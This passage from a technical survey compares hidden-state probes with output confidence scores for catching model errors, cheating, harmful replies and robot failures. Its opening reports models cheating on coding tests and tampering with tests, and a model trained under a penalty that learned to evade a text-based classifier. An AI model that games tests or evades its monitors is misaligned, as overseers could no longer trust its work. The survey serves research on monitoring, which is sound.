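Jiang and colleagues also used the sensor's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for evading the sensor. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 85% without a penalty to 1.5% with a strong one, and the model produced more honest solutions. A weak penalty hardly helped. When the penalty came from a classifier that read only the words of the code, the model learned to evade the classifier, but the hidden-state sensor still flagged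 96% of the resulting shortcuts. Most runs lasted only 120 training steps, and longer training might teach the model to evade the sensor as well.

### Harmful replies in dialogue

In conversation, a reply can sound polite and supportive while leading towards dangerous advice. *AERIC* (2026) describes a same-pass sensor meant to raise the alarm before such a reply becomes openly harmful. It reads one layer of Qwen3-8B or of a small Gemma 4 model and adds up three linear scores:

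$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The first, $f_t$, estimates whether harm is about to begin. In training, the researchers labelled a token positive if the first harmful passage started within the next 16 tokens. If harm began at token 40, for example, tokens 24 to 40 were positive. The second, $c_t$, detects signs of a safe and supportive reply, so that an emotional conversation doesn't set off the alarm by itself. The third, $r_t$, measures how far the hidden state has moved from the prompt in an unsafe direction. The sensor learned this direction from pairs of safe and unsafe replies. An exponential moving average then smooths the total.

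The labels for the first score come from openly harmful text, but the main tests use subtler harm. With Qwen's hidden states, the AUROC was 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which safety depends on context, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that checks text as it appears, scored 0.683 and 0.822, though the error ranges overlap. On the advice set, the forecasting score alone reached only 0.687, and adding the signs of a safe reply raised this to 0.843, so most of the success there came from recognizing good advice rather than predicting bad advice.

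These AUROCs are calculated from the sensor's score at the end of the reply, so they don't test early warning. To test that, the researchers gave the models two sets of harmful requests and told them to answer without refusing. With Qwen, the alarm went off within the first 64 tokens in 64% of replies on one set and 68% on the other. Around nine in ten of those alarms came within the first eight tokens.

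Such early alarms may be a response to the request itself, since every request was harmful and the sensor has access to the prompt's hidden state. The researchers did not mark where harm began in these replies, so nobody can tell how many alarms came before that point.

The false alarm rate on ordinary conversations is also uncertain. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of safe replies in a separate part of the training source would trigger an alarm, but the alarm tests contain no harmless requests to check whether that rate holds elsewhere. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught far fewer replies, 11% on the first set, but it used its built-in decision rule and may have had fewer false alarms.

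On 63 prompts with replies of up to 64 tokens, the sensor increased the average response time by 2.34%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

### Early warning and unfamiliar tasks

| Target | When the signal appears | Largest change from the training data | AUROC after that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities (Obeso and colleagues) | With the invented words | From factual answers to mathematics | 0.864 |
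| Ungrounded tool calls (*Actionable Hallucination Detection*) | With the parameter's name, before the call runs | Other software services | 0.616 for the passive probe, 0.925 for the adapter |
| Reward hacking in three models (March 2026) | Early in Llama, late in Qwen | New mixtures of the same training data | Not reported |
| Cheating on code (Jiang and colleagues) | Strengthens during the turn, before the tests run | A different programming benchmark | 0.634 |
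| Harmful dialogue (*AERIC*) | Often within eight tokens, but the start of harm is unmarked | From open to implicit harm | 0.714 to 0.858 |

None of these experiments shows that a sensor can reliably detect bad text before the first bad word is written. Readings from the prompt alone can indicate that a question is risky, but not which citation will be wrong. Sensors during generation are therefore most useful when bad text can still be caught before it has an effect, such as in a tool call that has not run or a paragraph that the user has not yet seen.

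How well a probe works on unfamiliar tasks seems to depend partly on how varied its training data is. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on answers about law, medicine, science and history, and these worked almost as well on medical questions from a new source. Probes they trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many trivia examples they added. The passive tool-call probe was trained on one family of simulated tasks and lost most of its usefulness on another.

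Detecting misbehaviour on new problems is also easier than detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. When Jiang and colleagues left some types of cheating out of training, their detectors still recognized cheating in the solution itself with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.76 to 0.82 on tampering with tests. On the different programming benchmark, the sensor that had done best in cross-validation scored 0.634, while an attention probe that had done slightly worse in cross-validation scored 0.917. If the law firm chose between two citation probes by testing them only on landlord disputes, it could easily pick the one that does worse on employment cases.

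## Sensors compared with confidence scores for finished answers

Before installing a citation probe, the law firm should check whether a simpler method would work. The assistant gives every token a probability as it writes, and it may have given low probabilities to the tokens of *Harlow v. Brandt*. Confidence scoring estimates how likely an answer is to be right using this kind of evidence, all of which comes from the model's output. It needs no hooks and often no training.

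### How to score confidence

The simplest score is the top-token probability, the highest probability in the model's distribution over the next token. To score a whole answer, the software can add up the logarithms of the probabilities $p_t$ of the tokens the model chose:

$$\ln P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

If a citation's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its log-probability is ln 0.36, or about −1.02. Longer answers get lower totals because they have more tokens, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens. The result here is −0.34, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.71 per token.

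Entropy also takes the alternatives into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If the model gives two tokens 50% each, the top-token probability is 50% and the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one token 50% and fifty others 1% each, the top-token probability is still 50%, but the entropy is 2.65.

These scores mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model can put nearly all its probability on a deadline of 30 days but divide it between "30 days" and "thirty days". Sampling several answers to the same question helps to separate the two. Suppose the firm asks five times how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and the assistant answers "30 days", "Thirty days", "Within 30 days", "14 days" and "Two weeks". All five strings differ, so exact matching finds no agreement, and the entropy over the strings is ln 5, or 1.61. Grouped by meaning, three answers say 30 days and two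 say 14. The agreement is then 60%, and the entropy over the groups is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

This is the semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It would be zero if all five answers meant the same thing, even if they were wrong. A model that has learned the wrong deadline may give it all five times.

The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence, as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain". This works even if the provider shows customers only text.

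### Where stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies how the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 arrives at the confidence it states. The researchers gave the model a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. The model might work out the rating only when it reaches the request, or it might evaluate the answer straight away and store the result.

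The evidence favours the view that the model stores its confidence before it is asked to state it. When the researchers took the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence case and put it into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two cases with the same confidence had much less effect. The line break comes before the request for confidence, so the model can't have been preparing for the request at that point.

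The researchers also blocked attention between particular positions. When the final position, where the model writes its rating, could not attend to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. When it could not attend to the line break, the rating changed in up to 21% of cases. The line-break effect appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information probably reached the final position through the tokens in between.

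Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers less well than the average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

A sensor could in principle read the stored evaluation directly, without asking the model for a rating. The hidden state the sensor needs comes just after the answer, so the model has to process at least one more token. The firm would also have to find the equivalent position in a two-page memo, which contains many claims to evaluate and no single answer.

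### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it reads | Earliest score | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability, entropy | The next-token distribution | Before the model chooses the token | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Answer log-probability | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | End of the answer | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | After all the samples | One more answer per sample, plus the grouping | Text |
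| Stated confidence | The model's rating | After the answer | A short extra reply | Text |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Last prompt token | A few thousand multiplications per reading | The model's internals |

Access to the model often determines which method can be used. According to Kumaran and colleagues, most deployed models don't expose token probabilities, let alone hidden states, so an outside customer may be limited to methods that use only text. Sampling five memos instead of one would multiply the firm's generation costs by five. A probe avoids that cost but needs labelled examples.

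The methods also measure different things. A confidence score is meant to estimate whether an answer is right. If a user asks for a forged court order, the assistant may write a convincing one with high probabilities throughout, and its confidence score would not distinguish the forgery from an honest draft. A sensor can target the user's intent, the topic, or how far an agent has got with deleting a test. For such targets, the natural alternative to a sensor is a classifier that reads the text. Confidence scores are an alternative only when the target is error, and in that case the firm has to ask what a sensor adds.

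### Removing confidence from a probe's score

A probe trained to detect errors may only learn how confident the model is, because models tend to make more errors when they are less confident. Confidence can be measured from the output without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for confidence.

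The target is per-token loss, $-\ln p$ for the token that comes next in a text. The texts were human-written Wikipedia articles, so a high loss means that the model predicted the article badly, not that it made a false statement. Carmichael adopts this narrow target deliberately and doesn't claim that it measures truth or sound reasoning.

First, Carmichael fits a linear regression that predicts each token's loss from the top-token probability and the length of the hidden state vector. Carmichael then labels a token 1 if its residual, the actual loss minus the predicted loss, is positive, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how this works if the predicted loss is $5 - 5p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the top-token probability. This formula leaves out the vector length, and its slope is close to the one Carmichael found in four models.

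| Top-token probability | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Residual | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 | +3.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | +1.6 | 1 |

The second row shows a confident error, which a confidence score would miss. Each confidence level includes one token with each label, so a probe that learned only confidence would do no better than guessing.

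Next, Carmichael trains a linear probe on these labels, using hidden states from one layer of the unchanged model, and tests it on new text with a partial rank correlation. This statistic measures how well the probe's scores put tokens in order of loss after the effect of confidence is removed from both. With a single control, the formula is

$$\rho_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

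where $s$ is the probe's score, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the confidence. Suppose the probe's score has a rank correlation of 0.5 with loss, and confidence has a correlation of −0.7 with both. The partial correlation is then 0.02, so nearly all of the probe's success came from confidence. If the probe's score had a correlation of only −0.3 with confidence, the partial correlation would be 0.43.

In the last step, Carmichael applies a stricter control by training a small neural network to predict the loss from the model's final hidden state, which produces the output probabilities, and adding its prediction to the controls. Whatever remains is information that the probe found in a middle layer and the network did not recover from the final one.

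For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a probe's raw correlation with loss was 0.514. Controlling for confidence and vector length lowered it to 0.289, and the final-layer network lowered it further to 0.140. Across 14 models from six families, the same two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 44% to 76%). Reporting only a probe's raw score on this target therefore gives the probe credit for a good deal of information that was already in the output.

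Even these controls omit some of the information in the output. When Carmichael added entropy, GPT-2's correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211. The correlation for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which had started at 0.650, fell from 0.240 to 0.103. Carmichael treats values of 0.15 or less as practically no signal, so adding one more score that takes little compute moved Qwen below that threshold. In theory, the final-layer network could have computed the entropy, but it left Qwen with a correlation of 0.137, higher than the 0.103 left after adding entropy, so it evidently missed some of the information in the final layer.

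### Models where the signal disappears

In some models, almost no correlation remains after controlling for confidence. Pythia is a family of research models trained on the same data with similar methods. In six of its eight sizes, the remaining correlations were between 0.21 and 0.38. In the other two, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, they were 0.105 and 0.106. Both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, and no other size has 24 layers or 16 heads. A third model with this design, trained on deduplicated data, had a correlation of 0.100. Correlations were higher in both larger and smaller Pythia models, so size alone can't explain the low values.

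Something similar happens in Meta's Llama family. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 kept 0.286, but the 3-billion-parameter version kept 0.091 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 kept 0.093. Carmichael tried probing other layers and replacing the linear probe with small neural networks, but neither change brought the weak Pythia and Llama models up to the level of the others.

Training seems to matter as well as the architecture named in the title. Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, yet Mistral kept a correlation of 0.313. Carmichael also measured the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia during its training. The correlation was 0.314 after about 2 billion tokens of text, fell to 0.113, recovered to 0.214 and ended at 0.106, while the model's predictions of text kept improving. If training had stopped at the recovery,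 the model would have counted as healthy. So a probe that works on one model may not work on another of the same shape.

Too little training data can also produce a low correlation. On the smallest Qwen 2.5, the correlation stayed at about 0.15 until the probe had roughly 500 training tokens for every number in the hidden state, and then rose above 0.2. Carmichael trained the probes for the weak Llama models on more than a million tokens each, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain their results.

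### How many confident errors the probe catches

A correlation doesn't show how many errors a monitor would catch, so Carmichael also had the probe and the confidence score each flag the same share of tokens. In this test, an error is any token with a loss above the median, so half of all tokens count as errors. The table gives the percentage of errors that the probe flagged but the confidence score did not.

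| Model | Partial correlation | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 7.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.288 | 6.9% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Random scores on GPT-2 | – | – | 8.1% | 13.0% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. A monitor that flags 20% of tokens at random also flags 20% of the errors that confidence missed. On GPT-2, confidence missed about 65% of the errors, so random flagging would catch about 13% of all errors. The probe caught 14.9%, which is 1.9 percentage points more. At a 10% flag rate, it beat random flagging by 2.7 points. At a 20% flag rate, probes on the two Llama models, which have almost no signal by Carmichael's measure, catch nearly as many errors as probes on the models with a strong signal.

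The paper's most quoted result also lacks a comparison with random flags. Carmichael took probes trained on Wikipedia and applied them to three chat models answering questions about reading passages, medicine and common misconceptions. In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, the probe caught wrong answers that confidence missed at a 20% flag rate, amounting to 10.9% to 13.4% of all wrong answers. On the medical questions, Qwen got 40% wrong, so confidence could have caught anywhere from 20% of the errors, if it was useless, to 50%, if every flag was right. Random flags would then add between 10% and 16%, a range that includes the probe's 13.4%.

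The probes also failed on the cases that matter most to the firm. Among confidently wrong answers to the misconception questions, their AUROCs were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556. The experiments provide good evidence that hidden states contain information about loss beyond the top-token probability, but only weak evidence that this information would catch an invented citation that the assistant writes confidently.

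### Studies where confidence does as well or better

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes and confidence directly on 500 trivia questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Their confidence score was the probability of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length. It beat the probe in all five models with 410 million parameters or more, by 0.02 to 0.10 in AUROC. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, confidence scored 0.761 and the probe 0.660. In the two smallest models the probe was slightly ahead. (The paper's text puts the count at six models and the largest gap at 0.157, but neither figure matches its table of results.)

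Roy and colleagues reported the probe's best result over five positions, from the last prompt token to the fourth token of the answer, which favored the probe. But the probe had only about 400 questions to learn from at a time, and few correct answers from the smallest Pythia, which answered fewer than 50 of the 500 questions correctly. The confidence score needed no training and covered the whole answer.

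Roy and colleagues conclude that the probe's advantage is timing, because confidence scores can't exist before the model has generated any tokens. This is true of an answer's log-probability, but the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply is available at the last prompt token, at the same time as the hidden state.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used that early entropy as a baseline when they tested whether a model's confidence depends on details that can't affect the answer. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas tested. But the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 between the smallest floor and the largest, so its probability fell by a factor of 2.8.

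The researchers wrote 155 sets of four such problems and used algebra software to prove that the changed detail never affects the answer. They called a set sensitive if the log-probability dropped by at least 0.5. Half of the 140 sets they labelled for Qwen were sensitive. They then tested whether a probe could predict sensitivity from hidden states at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions.

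On 135 sets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, and a simple classifier trained on the entropy of the next-token distribution scored 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the two with a paired bootstrap, resampling the sets with replacement 10,000 times and calculating the difference in AUROC each time. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the test doesn't show which is better. The probe would have looked clearly successful if compared only with a classifier that read just the words of the problem, which scored 0.651. The label is computed from output probabilities, which may help the entropy baseline.

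*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes a detector that finds unsupported claims without access to the model that wrote them. It uses 33 features for each token, such as whether the word appears in the source document, whether the source supports the sentence, and how improbable the word is under TinyLlama, a small outside model. No single feature had an AUROC above 0.641. A classifier that combined the features for each token separately scored 0.730, and a recurrent network that processed the token sequence in both directions scored 0.840.

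The order helps because unsupported claims come in runs. In Itkin's data, a token had a 90% chance of being unsupported if the one before it was, and 0.6% if it wasn't. Itkin also cites a finding by Jakob Snel and Seong Joon Oh that entropy detects the first token of a hallucination fairly well, with an AUROC near 0.8, but is close to chance on the tokens that follow. For example, the assistant may have been uncertain at "Harlow" in *Harlow v. Brandt*, but once the invented name is in the text, the rest can follow with high probability.

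Itkin's 0.840 is higher than the 0.733 published for one detector based on a model's internal activations, but the two figures come from separate papers. On matched data, Itkin tested attention weights from an outside model in the same recurrent network. They scored 0.838, against 0.819 for the 33 text features, and both together scored 0.866. The study shows that a probe that scores each token separately may lose to a detector that uses the neighbouring tokens, but it doesn't show that text is a better input than a model's internals. A version that only read forwards, as a live monitor must, scored 0.802.

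### Calibration

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar scores and average the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its answers that were right. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, reflects both calibration and ranking.

The physics study had mixed results on these measures. The probe had the better Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214 for entropy, but entropy had the lower calibration error. At a false positive rate of 10%, entropy caught 36% of the sensitive sets and the probe caught 29%, although the probe had the higher AUROC.

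Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested three confidence scores: stated confidence, agreement among five samples and the entropy of the sampled answers. They used eight sets of questions, including fact-checking and judging whether an agent's actions were safe. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Rescaling the scores using labelled examples lowered the calibration error across all the questions combined, but the error within individual datasets remained between 0.14 and 0.18.

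Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel when datasets are combined. Suppose every answer scores 0.7, and the answers are right 90% of the time on landlord disputes and 50% of the time on employment cases. With equal numbers of each, the scores look perfectly calibrated overall, but they are 20 points too low on landlord disputes and 20 points too high on employment cases. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

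The same researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B's finished answers, but tested them only on choosing between the model's answer and a human's. On values questions, choosing with a linear probe gave 48.3% accuracy, compared with 46.1% for the humans alone and 41.0% for Qwen alone. On factual questions that needed a web search, it gave 80.4%, the same as the humans alone. No method based on output or hidden states consistently beat the more accurate of the two sources. These results also depend on the human answers, so they don't show whether the probes detected Qwen's errors better than its confidence scores did.

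### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Target | Where the sensor reads | Confidence baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmichael | Loss on Wikipedia text | Every token | Top-token probability, then a final-layer network | Some signal left in most models |
| Roy and colleagues | Wrong trivia answers | One of the first five positions | Probability of the whole answer | Confidence ahead in the five larger models |
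| Mishra and colleagues | Sensitivity to an irrelevant detail | Last prompt token | Entropy, fitted to the labels | No clear difference |
| Obeso and colleagues | Invented names, dates and citations | Every token of an entity | Several scores, including semantic entropy | Probe well ahead on long answers |

Answer length probably explains the largest disagreement, which is between Obeso and colleagues' results with entity probes and those of the trivia study. A trivia answer is a few tokens long and consists almost entirely of the fact, so its probability is close to the model's probability for that fact. In a longer text such as a memo, most of the uncertainty is about wording. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for the smaller Llama lost its lead on trivia, which fits this explanation. They also had far more labelled answers than the trivia study, which had 500.

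The choice of baseline can determine the result. A probe is trained on labelled examples, while a raw entropy score isn't, so comparing the two gives the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden states. Mishra and colleagues removed this advantage by training a classifier on entropy with the same labels. In Carmichael's study, adding entropy as a control cut Qwen's remaining signal by more than half.

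Differences between models matter too, but Carmichael's measure doesn't seem to predict how well a probe will detect wrong answers. In the trivia study, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, one of the models with almost no signal left, had the best probe of all seven, only 0.023 behind its confidence score. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia kept more signal, with a correlation of 0.240 on Wikipedia text, yet its probe trailed its confidence score by the widest margin. The firm would therefore have to test a probe on the exact model and target.

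### Measuring what the sensor adds

None of these studies shows that an error probe should replace confidence scores. The firm would do better to test whether adding the citation probe to those scores catches more invented cases. It can do this in four steps.

1. **Decide when the firm needs the score.** If the alarm has to sound as each citation ends, the baseline can include the probabilities and entropies of the citation's tokens but not five sampled memos. If a clerk reviews memos the next day, sampling is a fair competitor.
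2. **Fit the confidence baseline.** The engineers train a logistic regression to predict invented citations from the top-token probability, the entropy and the average log-probability. They add simple facts such as the citation's length, so that the probe gets no credit for them later.
3. **Add the sensor.** A second regression uses the same inputs plus the probe's score. The scores used to train it must come from probes that did not see those memos in training, or the regression will trust the probe too much.
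4. **Compare both on the same new memos.** The engineers set both thresholds for the same false positive rate and count the invented citations that each version catches.

Testing both versions on the same memos makes the test more likely to detect a real difference. Suppose that out of 100 invented citations, each in a different memo, the baseline catches 40 and the combined version catches 52. If each version had been tested on a separate group of 100, two equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about one time in eleven. But if both were tested on the same 100, the engineers can look at the citations on which they disagree. If the combined version caught 15 that the baseline missed, and the baseline caught 3 that the combined version missed, equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time.

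Confirming a small gain requires a large sample. In the physics study, the interval around the difference of 0.033 extended about 0.107 to each side. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so confirming this difference would take roughly 1,400 sets of problems instead of 135. When Mishra and colleagues added hidden states to a model with nine other measurements, the AUROC rose by more, from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain still just included zero.

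If the second regression detects no more invented citations than the first, the firm doesn't need the hooks and can use the probabilities the assistant already computes. The same four steps apply to detecting requests to forge a court order, but the baseline in step 2 should then be a classifier run on the request.

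## Sensors in robot, image and diffusion models

Sensors for robot and diffusion models use the same probes and thresholds as those for language models, but the time available to act on an alarm is different. A language model doesn't change the words it has already written, so a sensor can follow the text as it grows. A robot's output is movement, and some mistakes, such as dropping a cup, can't be undone. A diffusion model revises its whole output many times before finishing, so a half-finished image can still change completely.

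### Robots that fall behind schedule

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "put the knife in the bowl", and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot movements. The open model π0.5, for example, is built on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model.

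Robots fail in many ways, and examples of each are expensive to collect. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes*, avoided the problem by training a sensor for π0.5 only on successful runs. A linear probe reads the hidden states at one layer, averaged over the tokens, and estimates how much of the task remains. The label for step $t$ of a successful run with $T$ steps is

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

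so it falls from 1 to 0. In use, the software compares the probe's estimate $\hat{\zeta}_t$ with the value expected at that time, where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run:

$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe estimates that 0.70 of the task remains, the score is the difference, 0.45, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.30. A run that is ahead of schedule has a negative score and doesn't set off the alarm.

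The researchers trained the probe on 300 successful runs of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 new runs, half of them failures. The table compares it with two earlier detectors that use the same hidden states. FAIL-Detect also learns only from successful runs, while SAFE was trained on 300 failed runs as well. For the "new tasks" columns, the researchers trained each detector on three tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 ways to split the six tasks.

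| Detector | Whole runs, familiar tasks | Whole runs, new tasks | Single moments, familiar tasks | Single moments, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.794 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| SAFE (small neural network) | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.866 |

The progress probe's AUROC hardly changes on new tasks, while FAIL-Detect loses most of its usefulness. But the progress probe is clearly worse than both other methods at distinguishing moments before a failure from moments after it on familiar tasks.

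It is also slow to raise the alarm. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end. On average, the alarm came 60% of the way through. A version of SAFE with a memory caught 72% by the end, and its alarm came at 53%. These times are measured from the start of the task, so they don't show how long after the mistake each alarm came.

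Part of the signal may come from elapsed time. Once a run lasts longer than the average success, the expected remainder turns negative, and the score keeps rising even if the probe's estimate stays at zero. Failed runs presumably last longest, because nothing ends them before the time limit. The study's comparisons don't include an alarm based on elapsed time alone, which would have been a useful baseline.

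The evidence from a real robot arm is thinner. The tests covered six tasks with 20 runs each, half of them failures. For single moments, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is much worse than guessing. The reported average is 0.78, but the six figures average 0.72. FAIL-Detect averages 0.76 when calculated the same way, so the progress probe's reported lead on familiar tasks depends on how the tasks are combined. Its lead on new tasks, 0.81 against 0.69, is firmer. Oddly, the score for coffee beans rose to 0.84 when that task was left out of training, which suggests that 20 runs can establish little. The paper reports no false alarm rates or delays for the real arm.

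The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that judges progress from video. The robot's own hidden states seem to help. In a separate comparison, a progress probe on π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.93, while one on the original PaliGemma, which had no robot training, had 0.88. Much of the evidence is therefore visible to an outside observer, as it was for factual errors in text.

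### Predicting a failed grasp

An alarm 60% of the way through a task may come too late to stop the robot from knocking over a cup. In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) tried to predict failure before the gripper closes. Their monitor needs only the camera images and the action chunk that the robot's controller has already produced. It doesn't read the controller's hidden states, so it could work with a controller whose internals are secret.

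The forecast comes from a separate world model, a network trained on unlabelled recordings to predict how a scene will change under given movements. It predicts a vector of 384 numbers instead of a picture. Half a second before the gripper is due to close, the software uses the world model and the planned movements to predict the vector for half a second after closure. A linear probe then estimates from that vector whether the grasp will fail. The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds.

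The researchers tested four kinds of grasp, with 50 live runs each. After an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds and then carried on, so the researchers could see whether the grasp actually failed.

| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% | 0.960 |
| Box | 100% | 25% | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% | 0.930 |
| Towel | 76% | 4% | 0.904 |

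A similar probe on the current view, without the forecast, had AUROCs of only 0.83 to 0.86. The forecast also depends on the planned movements, not just on how risky the scene looks. When the researchers kept the images from a successful grasp but substituted movements from a failed one, the estimated chance of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object.

ContactGuard checks only one moment, so it can't detect a robot that wanders off without closing its gripper. A progress probe might detect that, but it might catch a bad grasp too late to stop it. The two could work together, although nobody has compared them on the same robot. Aborting also leaves the task unfinished, so something else has to decide what the robot does next.

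### A reading has a layer and a step

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current version, and a fixed rule uses the estimate to produce a slightly cleaner one. After perhaps 50 steps, the result is an image. Many systems run these steps on a compressed form of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

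A diffusion model runs its network again at every denoising step, so each hidden state belongs to a layer, a position in the image and a step. A network with 30 layers and 50 steps has 1,500 combinations of layer and step. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), a study of video models, trained a separate linear probe for each layer at each step it examined. Picking the best of so many probes on the test data can exaggerate its accuracy even more than in a language model.

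Replay is also harder for image diffusion models than for language models, because a finished image doesn't include the noise it started from, whereas a finished text contains the tokens that produced its hidden states. To recover the original hidden states, an investigator needs the saved starting noise and any noise the sampler added later. Otherwise the investigator has to estimate a path backwards from the image.

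### Programs written by diffusion

Diffusion language models apply the same idea to text. They start with a row of blanks, called masks, and fill and update many positions over several steps. If the law firm's assistant worked this way, it might write the end of a memo before the middle, and a sensor might detect the citation to *Harlow v. Brandt* while the model could still change it.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict a program's correctness from the hidden states of six such models. They labelled each program by running its unit tests. Their probe was a difference-of-means direction, applied to hidden states averaged over the reply. To control for difficulty, they compared passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem. The best AUROC for each model ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82.

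The probe could still be identifying failing programs by their style. The researchers therefore made small changes to working code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared versions that passed with versions that failed after the same kind of change. For DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.670 on one set of problems and 0.692 on another. The probe evidently detects something besides style, though not very accurately.

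Confidence scores did about as well as the probe. On a separate set of DiffuCoder's attempts, the probe scored 0.842 and the entropy of the output tokens scored 0.838. A second confidence score, which required masking the reply and running the model again, reached 0.798. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, the probe scored 0.677 and the log-probability of the answer scored 0.703.

DiffuCoder's lead of 0.004 is too small to be meaningful. The comparison used 19 problems with five attempts each, so no problem had more than six pairs of passing and failing attempts. Reversing a single pair would change the average by at least 0.009. The researchers also chose the probe's best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe. They acknowledge this and draw no conclusion about statistical significance.

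The experiment used DiffuCoder's hidden states from the last denoising step, when the program was complete. It therefore didn't test the most attractive possibility, which is a warning while the program can still change. Steering didn't repair programs either. DiffuCoder solved 14 of 30 tasks when its hidden states were steered towards "correct", compared with 15 without steering and 5 when they were steered the other way.

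### Stopping unsafe images early

Image generators provide better evidence of early detection. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a sensor that uses a common feature of these systems, classifier-free guidance. At every step, the generator runs once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Both sets of hidden states already exist, so the sensor can subtract one from the other:

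$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\text{no prompt}}$$

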